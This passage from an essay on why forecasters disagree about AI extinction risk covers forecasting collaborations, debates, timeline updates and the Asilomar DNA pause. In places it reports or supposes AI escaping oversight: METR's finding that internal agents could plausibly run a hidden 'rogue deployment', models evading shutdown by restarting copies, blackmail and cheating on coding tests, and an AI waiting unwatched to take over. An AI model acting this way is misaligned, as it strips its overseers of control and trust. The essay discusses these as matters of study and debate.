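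Yael doesn't expect even that much convergence, because by Yael's own probabilities the later forecast will average 22.9%, the same as now. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael's forecast to fall. All the expected convergence comes from their disagreement over what METR will find. For a crux to bring two people like this much closer, they would have to disagree sharply about the answer, and at least one of their forecasts would have to depend heavily on it.

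A yes would have raised the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes, compared with 25% for the median worried participant. The worried group also disagreed among themselves about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

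METR has since come closer to such a finding. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which some of them would operate by themselves without anyone's knowledge, and they plausibly had a motive for doing so.

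That doesn't yet settle the question, because "plausibly" is weaker than a firm conclusion, and starting a small rogue deployment inside a company is easier than surviving outside it while people try to shut it down. The wording is also open to argument. Evaluators might count a model as avoiding shutdown if it rents space from several cloud providers and restarts whenever somebody deletes a copy, or they might expect it to break into a secure data centre, which would be much harder. James, one of the sceptics, had objected in 2023 that a model might have all three abilities "only barely".

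Even so, with four years to go, the median sceptic's 1% now looks much too low. If the answer is yes, that would support the worried group's view of how AI would develop. It would also push Blake and Yael further apart, even though this was the question most likely to bring them together.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement, one of which was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. The evidence is moderately against this. In a survey after the project, participants from both sides gave the best arguments for each view, and their versions matched well. Both sides said, for instance, that sceptics think extinction would require many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is very hard. Blake even wrote part of the case for worry in the voice of a worried person, complaining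 of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

This is close to the test of a steelman, but the organisers judged how well the summaries matched and didn't ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the worried group.

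The two sides also expected different things to happen by 2030, but the cruxes suggest that this explains little of their disagreement about 2100. Each of the better questions accounted for perhaps 5 to 10% of it. Several together might explain more, but nobody asked participants how they would react if, say, three alarming things happened at once. This is a gap in the study, because people who can explain away one warning sign may find it harder to explain away several.

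The worried group also most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seek power. Both groups considered a scenario in which most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, and the median forecast in each group gave it a 5% chance. If it happened, the worried group's median risk forecast would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. An alignment researcher trying to win over these sceptics with a better theory is therefore probably wasting effort, but a careful demonstration of dangerous behaviour might work.

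The third explanation, that the two groups expected different things in the longer term, did better. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But the sceptics expected the remaining tasks to matter a lot. They thought that AI would be slower to master physical work and that people might decide not to use it widely. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three sceptics saying never.

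The sides came much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and counted more kinds of harm. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or reducing average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
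| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the total because each figure is a separate median.)

This agreement is easy to overstate, partly because it depends on putting different disasters in the same category. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would make life much worse, compared with the worried group's 2%. The two sides also draw different practical conclusions from the same total, because people who expect the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations.

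One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". On that view, the two sides could agree on a good deal of policy without agreeing on a forecast.

The last explanation was that the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

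These differences can determine how people interpret the same event. Ten of the 22 participants said they would be more worried about AI if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would be less worried, and four said neither. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful and others as a sign that people had learned to control it, so the growth itself would not settle their disagreement.

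None of the four explanations deals directly with values. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of each side into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The moral premises could matter here too, because two people who agree on every forecast may still disagree about how much risk it is right to take for a cure for ageing, as Bostrom's argument for speed shows.

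### Waiting for one's own side

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds by 2030. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates of the chance of catastrophe had halved.

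If the researchers did say they had changed their minds, the median worried participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question wouldn't change their forecasts. One sceptic, Gus, wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their change of mind would mean little unless Gus knew their reasons. As a result, this question was expected to increase disagreement more than any other. If the researchers don't change their minds, the worried group will become more worried and the sceptics' forecasts will stay the same.

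This could be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is often sensible, because a careful person who shares your assumptions and has changed their forecast has probably learned something that would persuade you too. The risk is that eleven people who would each change their forecast if the others did may all wait for one another while the evidence builds up.

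The most prominent critic may therefore not be the best one for alignment researchers to approach. A superforecaster who changed their mind after examining METR's tests might influence other superforecasters more than any alignment researcher could. Likewise, a critic who convinced Christiano or Shah would probably change the field more than one who won a public argument with it.

### Whether little movement means failure

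With 11 people on each side, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so two or three different recruits could have changed it noticeably. The rankings of the cruxes are even less reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues say that when they allowed for chance, only a few questions kept their places.

The project also had no comparison group. If another 22 people had made the same forecasts in April and May 2023 without talking to each other, their changes would have shown how much of the movement came from the news about GPT-4. A comparison group would also have helped account for a statistical effect in which people chosen for their extreme views often give less extreme answers when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. Both effects make the discussions look more persuasive than they were, so they strengthen the finding that long engagement changed little.

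The recruitment makes that finding harder to apply to the field's strongest critics. The organisers chose cooperative people and left out anyone with a forecast in the middle. Several sceptics regarded a 1% risk of catastrophe as high. They didn't think the danger was a marketing device, as Gebru does, or that talk of superintelligence was science fiction. Open Philanthropy, which funded alignment research, also helped choose the worried participants. Critics who accepted less of the field's outlook might have changed their minds even less, or raised objections that none of these 22 people thought of.

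The focus on near-total destruction also affects the results. The participant who moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover counted towards convergence without necessarily being any less alarmed. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the worried and 1% among the sceptics. That factor of 32 is still large, but much smaller than a factor of 250.

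Little movement would be a clear failure if the aim had been agreement, and a bad sign if one side had ignored strong new evidence. But many of these participants already knew the main arguments, and someone who hears a familiar argument again has no reason to change their forecast. Isch and colleagues found that small changes are common in other fields as well.

The project also produced other results, including a ranked list of cruxes and dated forecasts that other people can check. Most of the questions will resolve in 2030, when we can see which side predicted the near future more accurately. It is harder to judge whether the project was worth well over a thousand hours of people's time, since a good survey might have found some of the same cruxes in much less time.

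### Audiences and newcomers

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the collaboration ended, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The debate was much shorter than the collaboration and reached many more people.

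Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed.

That result is very weak evidence. As von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many did. If 400 people chosen at random had replied, chance could easily have moved the result by four or five points, and people who answer an email aren't a random sample.

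A net swing also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A three-point swing could mean that three in every hundred people switched sides, or that 30 switched one way and 27 the other. The second would mean that the debate changed most of the minds it could reasonably have been expected to change, rather than almost none. The organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes to tell the difference.

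In a post about the debate that Bengio and Tegmark lost to LeCun and Mitchell, von Wendt writes that he is heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, thought their arguments were much stronger, and wondered how they could have lost. One commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, because LeCun and Mitchell's points were already familiar. People who respond to new information should change their views in this way, but a vote on who won would not show this change. Bengio also corrected the post in a comment, pointing out that the 10 to 50% von Wendt had listed as his estimate of existential risk was about whether superhuman AI would arrive.

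A later survey did match people's answers from before and after an event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the five researchers in the worried group's crux, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

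About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

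How much people moved depended on what they had already heard.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had not heard of the arguments before.) The expert row includes only two people, so we can conclude almost nothing about experts from it. But the overall pattern fits the 2023 collaboration. Weeks of discussion may barely shift the views of people who know the subject well, even though an hour can shift the views of people who are new to it.

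Kestin and Soares don't show that the newcomers' judgment improved. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that people had really changed their minds. But a one-sided, persuasive talk could raise both. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour with Soares, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Some may also have felt that they ought to give a higher estimate. Soares wrote the paper with the man who questioned him, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

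The event also left newcomers and experts further apart. Their estimates were similar beforehand, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. If experts are more accurate, the newcomers moved in the wrong direction, although a sceptic could equally suspect that the experts had stopped listening to new arguments.

The wording of the Harvard question makes its results hard to compare directly with those of the 2023 collaboration. The question counted a permanent loss of human power, which the collaboration's definition largely left out. Respondents also had to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies, so the three concerned participants who became less worried in 2023 because governments were paying attention would have had no reason to lower their answers.

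A second event could help show whether newcomers learn about the risk or are just swayed by the speaker. The organisers could randomly assign them to hear either Soares or an equally skilled sceptic, then ask both groups the same questions. If each group moved 12 points towards the speaker it heard, the talks would have changed minds without giving anyone a better idea of the risk. The organisers could then swap the speakers and survey everyone again a month later to see which arguments still persuaded people who had heard both sides.

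## Can a dispute between worldviews be narrowed?

The two sides in the 2023 collaboration differed partly over how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and no event before 2030 was likely to settle that. People who disagree about which kinds of argument to trust can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable AI would turn on people, and wonders whether to be reassured that most existing chatbots behave well. A sceptic says that if AI were dangerous in this way, there would be only a 20% chance of such good behaviour now. A worried researcher puts that chance at 95%, arguing that weak systems would behave well anyway. Both put it at 99% if AI were safe. With these invented figures, the chance of danger falls from 50% to 17% if the sceptic is right, and to 49% if the researcher is. Watching more chatbots won't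 bring the two together, because they disagree about how weak systems would behave if AI were dangerous.

### Arguments without experiments

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a sceptical response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and his colleagues founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to speed up automation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange goals that nobody can predict, and that a superintelligent system would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues' main complaint is that this theory makes no testable predictions about weaker systems.

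Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the behaviour fits human motives better than alien ones. They also object to the idea that good behaviour reveals almost nothing about an AI system's motives. They say the same reasoning would imply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be a poisoner.

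S.K., who replied to the essay passage by passage on the forum LessWrong, points out that no existing model could take over, so a model with bad motives would gain nothing by trying. This is a good reason to expect dangerous AI to behave well while it is weak. S.K. also thinks some of the misbehaviour is alien, such as a ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals.

The two sides did exchange some useful arguments about theory. Barnett and colleagues say that evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns, while AI training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They conclude that evolution's failure to give people predictable goals is weak evidence about AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that training adjusts those connections by a simple rule that could fit into DNA, so developers have much less control than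 this description suggests.

Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory with no successful predictions shouldn't be held with near-certainty. But an untestable theory can still be true, and their own optimism has a similar weakness. They expect developers to keep making AI safer by fixing problems as they appear, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Nobody can yet test whether that will still work on a system that could defeat its developers.

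Two of the forum's commenters tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. The worried one said that money would be worthless after a catastrophe, so the sceptic should pay now and collect a larger sum later if the world was still normal. The sceptic calculated that shares growing by 7.5% a year would multiply the money by 1.92 in nine years, so with a 25% chance of never being repaid, the repayment would have to be 1.92 ÷ 0.75, or 2.56 times the stake. They put off agreeing on the final terms, but paying in advance solves the problem that had spoiled Yudkowsky and Christiano's proposed bet on economic growth.

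### Evidence for governments

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related objection in 2024, arguing that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra, who built the biological-anchors forecast, strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has some sympathy for their rule against using such estimates in policy. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative. Scientists similarly exclude some good evidence so that people with different assumptions can agree on what remains.

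Science can be slow to reach a consensus. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like agreement on it. But Cotra thinks that if governments relied less on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good rules for AI.

She also thinks this caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR reported a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow programmers down. When her colleagues tried to test tools from later in the year, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. She still hopes for a consensus in time, since rapid progress also keeps producing new things to test.

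Cotra separates what a person believes from what a government may act on. Someone who privately gives catastrophe a 20% chance can accept that a law needs firmer evidence, and then discuss with a sceptic what evidence would be enough, which is easier than debating the 20%. This doesn't solve the problem of timing, though. A court can accept some wrongful acquittals because each does limited harm, but wrongly clearing a dangerous AI system might do unlimited harm.

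### Two pictures of the next decade

The clearest attempt to narrow a dispute like this began with two publications from April 2025. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Alexander and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. In their view, AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and organisations, laws and habits limit how quickly people deploy it, however fast the models improve.

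Some readers looked for a position halfway between the two worldviews. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why that is hard. A worldview's assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions support one another, so a person who takes half of each worldview may end up with inconsistent views. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

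The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor found it hard even to agree on which questions to ask. The team wanted to know what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045 and thought it a weakness that the other two had no detailed scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can usefully write one, because too much depends on what people and institutions choose to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor had similar trouble with Alexander's reply to their essay. They had predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution on the savannah was unlikely to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because they count tools and training as part of human ability. They decided not to answer him point by point, because they would probably have misread him in turn.

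Researchers could test Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting claim by giving AI systems and teams of trained forecasters the same questions. The two sides would first have to agree on which tools the forecasters may use. Narayanan and Kapoor allow simple automated tools, but forecasters who could consult the AI system itself would have little trouble keeping up with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. People can correct a misunderstanding at once, and they ask more basic questions when they know somebody will edit the conversation before publishing it.

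### The joint statement

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The group looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to everyone's surprise, couldn't find any. Carlini then drafted a statement based on conversations with both sides, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

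Many of the statement's eleven points depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. If that happened within ten years, the world would not be normal. | Whether it will probably happen within ten years |
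| Benchmarks | AI may outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still be unreliable at jobs such as booking a flight | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years or need much longer |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether it will soon matter more than any other technology |
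| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control a superhuman system |
| Automated AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in capability or meet outside bottlenecks |

They also agreed that current AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or weapons, that outsiders should audit leading developers, that whistleblowers need better protection and that governments need more technical expertise. Both thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

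The two sides found points of agreement without having to change their forecasts. They agreed mostly about the near future, about policies that make sense whichever forecast is right, and about what would follow if certain events happened. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an explosion in AI capability, but they can still say that a secret one would be dangerous, and that is enough for them to support disclosure rules.

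Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. Agreeing that AI is normal until strong AGI arrives, and not afterwards, just shifts the whole dispute to when it will arrive. Several other points of agreement are only claims that something is possible or wouldn't be very surprising, so almost no result could prove them wrong.

### How the shared expectations fared

By December 2026 AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, as both sides had thought possible. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, but against published numbers.

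Both sides had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation already looks wrong for mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, more proofs followed quickly, including some from Google. Alpöge's part in the work leaves some room to argue about "independently", but both sides had underestimated how soon AI would contribute to major mathematical discoveries.

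The statement also said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, two to four years later than their dates in April. The forecasts then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI system that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

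Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. (If speed-ups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

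They now think that an AI system able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at almost all tasks before 2028. That is close to strong AGI, so at least some of them no longer hold the shared expectation about 2029.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts go slightly too far, and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying about their pace. One answer is that the companies have an interest in people believing the claim. But a model that assigned a probability of under 4% to its main evidence needs fixing, and Lifland and colleagues say they haven't yet worked out why it went wrong.

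### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published their own position on the same day, 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They divided opinion by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. They accuse many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, of ignoring the obstacles. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously, and want to reform the institutions. In medicine, for instance, they would ask how to make drug trials faster without making them less safe.

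Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow social change has barely changed, but their research plans have moved closer to the AI 2027 team's concerns. In the 2025 guide, they said they didn't discuss AI that substantially improves itself because better technical design couldn't remove outside bottlenecks. A year later, measuring progress towards such AI is the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

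These rejections are compatible with METR's estimate. Soon after the joint statement appeared, a commenter asked whether the world would still be normal if AI did 60 to 70% of research tasks while people supplied the creative ideas. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the other 30% at their usual speed, research would go about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3). A doubling requires AI to do only half the work, so it fits both worldviews. A tenfold speed-up would require at least 90%, which is much harder to explain if people still do the difficult parts.

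Both sides had said in the joint statement that they were working on measures to distinguish their two futures. Such a threshold could be one of them, if they also agreed on how to measure the speed of research. It would not be decisive for Narayanan and Kapoor. They grant that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they have also written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make people doubt them, since they predict that AI's effects will be slow, not that its capabilities will improve slowly. Laboratory results therefore count for little against their view, a fault similar to the one Barnett and colleagues found in Yudkowsky and Soares. The difference is that researchers can already measure how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI.

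### The conversations of 2021

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued with Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance, and with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, about how hard alignment would be. They talked mostly in online chats, and MIRI published long transcripts. These conversations were looser than the 2025 workshop, which looked for specific disagreements about the next few years.

Ngo asked what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought his conclusions followed from deep principles, much as thermodynamics rules out a perpetual-motion machine before anyone examines the design. Their conversations didn't settle the matter, since Barnett and colleagues raised the same objection four years later.

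The 2021 discussions between Yudkowsky and Christiano did lead to the Olympiad bet, but Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* still calls Yudkowsky's central predictions of doom unfalsifiable. Christiano's views have since changed a lot. According to Mowshowitz, he warned in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. The speed of recent progress is much more likely to explain this change than anything Yudkowsky told him in 2021.

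### A procedure for theoretical disputes

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller have developed a more demanding procedure for arguments that experiments can't readily settle. Their procedure, described in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, has an advocate defend a theory and a critic attack it, with a neutral mediator if they want one.

1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what would answer the critic's concerns or show that the theory needs revision.
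2. The critic writes a steelman of the theory and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects any mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that none of them rests on a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas already in the published theory. They repeat the third and fourth steps as often as necessary.
5. Either the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has saved the theory, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas or revisions. Some objections may end one way and some the other.

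Supervision in the second step addresses a problem raised in the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay. One commenter wished Barnett and colleagues had strengthened Yudkowsky and Soares's argument before attacking it, since an AI system's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous. Another replied that this would be a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject. If Soares supervised the steelman, he could say whether it was still his argument.

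To succeed, the collaboration has to produce an insight that goes well beyond the existing literature, so if the advocate easily answers every objection, the two have nothing to publish yet. But they don't have to end up agreeing about the theory.

McQueen and Müller took turns criticizing each other's theories. McQueen first defended a theory he developed with the philosopher David Chalmers, which links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states. Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. With Ian Durham as mediator, they built the simplest case they could and found that the theory needed surprisingly many extra terms to distinguish between conscious experiences. They then swapped roles, and McQueen wrote a steelman of Müller's theory. Swapping gives each person a reason to be fair, because the other will soon be the critic.

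Alignment researchers could try the procedure on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people will get only one chance to align superintelligence, with Soares as the advocate and Barnett as the critic. In a published objection, Barnett argues that no sharp line separates harmless AI from AI that could defeat humanity. He says that Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, in which people can find and fix problems.

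In the steelman, Barnett might write that the claim doesn't require a sudden jump, because at some point an AI system will have its first real chance of winning, and everything developers know will come from systems that never had one. Barnett could then object that intermediate systems will have chances to win smaller things, such as money or computing power, and that developers will learn from how they behave. Soares might reply that a system planning to take over would pass up those chances to avoid being caught.

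If the published theory doesn't already say that AI systems will recognise such opportunities and wait for better ones, Soares would have to add it as an assumption. That would be useful, because researchers can partly test the assumption now. They could give models opportunities of different sizes, vary how likely the models are to think they are being watched, and see whether they hold back. Two people who disagreed about whether theory counts would then have an experiment that matters to both.

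So far, only the template's inventors appear to have used it in this exact form, on two theories they had developed themselves and with a colleague each respected. Barnett and colleagues have compared Yudkowsky and Soares's methods to theology, so a year of supervised steelmanning may be a lot to ask. The condition for success also undervalues some useful work that produces no new argument. If Barnett dropped an objection after finding that it rested on a misunderstanding, readers would benefit from knowing that.

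### A map for onlookers

Onlookers can also study a dispute without the disputants' help. *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, uses language models to study disagreements about AI risk among guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two models separately broke down what the guests said into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their answers. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never spoken to each other. They looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others.

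The study compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and found that 82% reached incompatible conclusions. The figure was 37% for arguments about AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships. The table shows where the root disagreements about existential risk lay, except for a small remainder that were about definitions.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
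|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed on the current facts, and both wanted to avoid extinction. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence, disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. An onlooker can therefore ignore much of the argument and look for evidence on those two questions. Where people disagree about values, as they more often did over AI companions, more evidence may not help, and they may have to negotiate.

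This takes far less effort than weeks of discussion, and it covers people who would never agree to take part. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and a real conversation might clear up some of the contradictions. The models also had to fill in unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they didn't check the later judgment about which disagreements were fundamental.

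The study's five kinds of premise also include no separate category for disagreements about which arguments to trust. LeCun says that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy says that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The study classes this as a dispute about facts. But the two could agree on the history of technology and still disagree about whether it is any guide to superintelligence, so collecting more historical examples would not settle the dispute.

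## What happened when biologists faced calls to stop

The history of past technologies can show how researchers respond when asked to stop, though not whether superintelligence is dangerous. Biologists have faced that request at least twice, over recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) in the 1970s and over mirror life (a kind of organism that nobody has yet built) in 2024. Both times, some of those who asked for a halt had been planning to do the work themselves.

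### The pause and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan at a workshop, called Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg asked other scientists what they thought and then put off that part of the experiment.

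Two years later, researchers had enzymes that could join almost any two pieces of DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that everyone observed it.

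The pause gave Berg time to organise a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. He chose the final list of about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until it was over.

The participants disagreed a good deal. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The members sheepishly admitted that they had too little. On another panel, only Andrew Lewis refused to sign a report that would have let work on animal viruses resume under existing rules. He wanted researchers to develop safer carriers for the DNA first. A day later the panel issued a more cautious version, which all eight members signed.

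On the last morning the participants agreed that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five voted against the final statement. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. The next day an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

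The meeting was probably too short. One panel's report had already discussed how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to think about this properly. Biologists didn't dismiss the danger until a conference in Falmouth in 1977.

### Who and what Asilomar left out

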